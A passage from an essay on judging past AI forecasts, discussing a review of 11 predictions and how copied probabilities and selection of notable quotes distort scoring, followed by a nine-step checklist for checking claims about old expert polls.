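Another of the 11 predictions, by Aidan McLau, was that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. He called this likely and gave it a 60% chance. jessicata marked the prediction "false". The event didn't happen in 2025, but that doesn't make the 60% false. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution eight months after the deadline, and the verdict would have been the same if it had taken a century. Probabilities can also be lost when people copy predictions. jessicata listed a forecast about models that keep learning after training as a plain "I believe", and its author pointed out that the original gave a probability of about 75% and that the deadline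 hadn't yet passed.

Eight of the 11 predictions expected too much of AI, whereas forecasters in the tournament and the 2022 survey expected too little. Someone who had bet against AI every time would have beaten most of the forecasters in the review. The difference most likely comes from how the predictions were gathered. In the tournament and the survey, the organizers chose the questions and every participant answered them. jessicata instead collected notable predictions, and points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. The review is therefore poor evidence about experts in general, though it is good evidence about the people it covers.

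### A checklist for old polls

Someone who is shown an old poll and told that the experts were right, or wrong, can check the claim as follows.

1. Find the original statement, its deadline and the answers on offer. Later reports may have dropped a date, a probability or an "uncertain" option.
2. Make sure that the deadline has passed. If a measurement decides the matter, it should be the same one the experts were forecasting, down to the success rate and the set of tasks.
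3. Find out who judged the outcome and whether the rules existed beforehand. If they didn't, try two or three reasonable readings of the statement and see whether the verdict changes.
4. Ask who chose the statements, and when. A list fixed in advance that everyone answered is much better evidence than a collection of memorable quotations.
5. Count the statements and the people. Be unimpressed by one perfect score on four statements from a panel of eight, and even less impressed if all four statements depended on the same trend.
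6. Work out what someone who assumed no change would have scored on the same list.
7. Separate the wrong "trues" from the wrong "falses", and decide which would have done more harm to a person who relied on them.
8. Look at how the panel split. If five of eight experts were wrong, three were right, and "the experts were wrong" is a poor description of that.
9. Look for probabilities that the same people gave at about the same time. Without them, a wrong "false" doesn't show how surprised the expert was.
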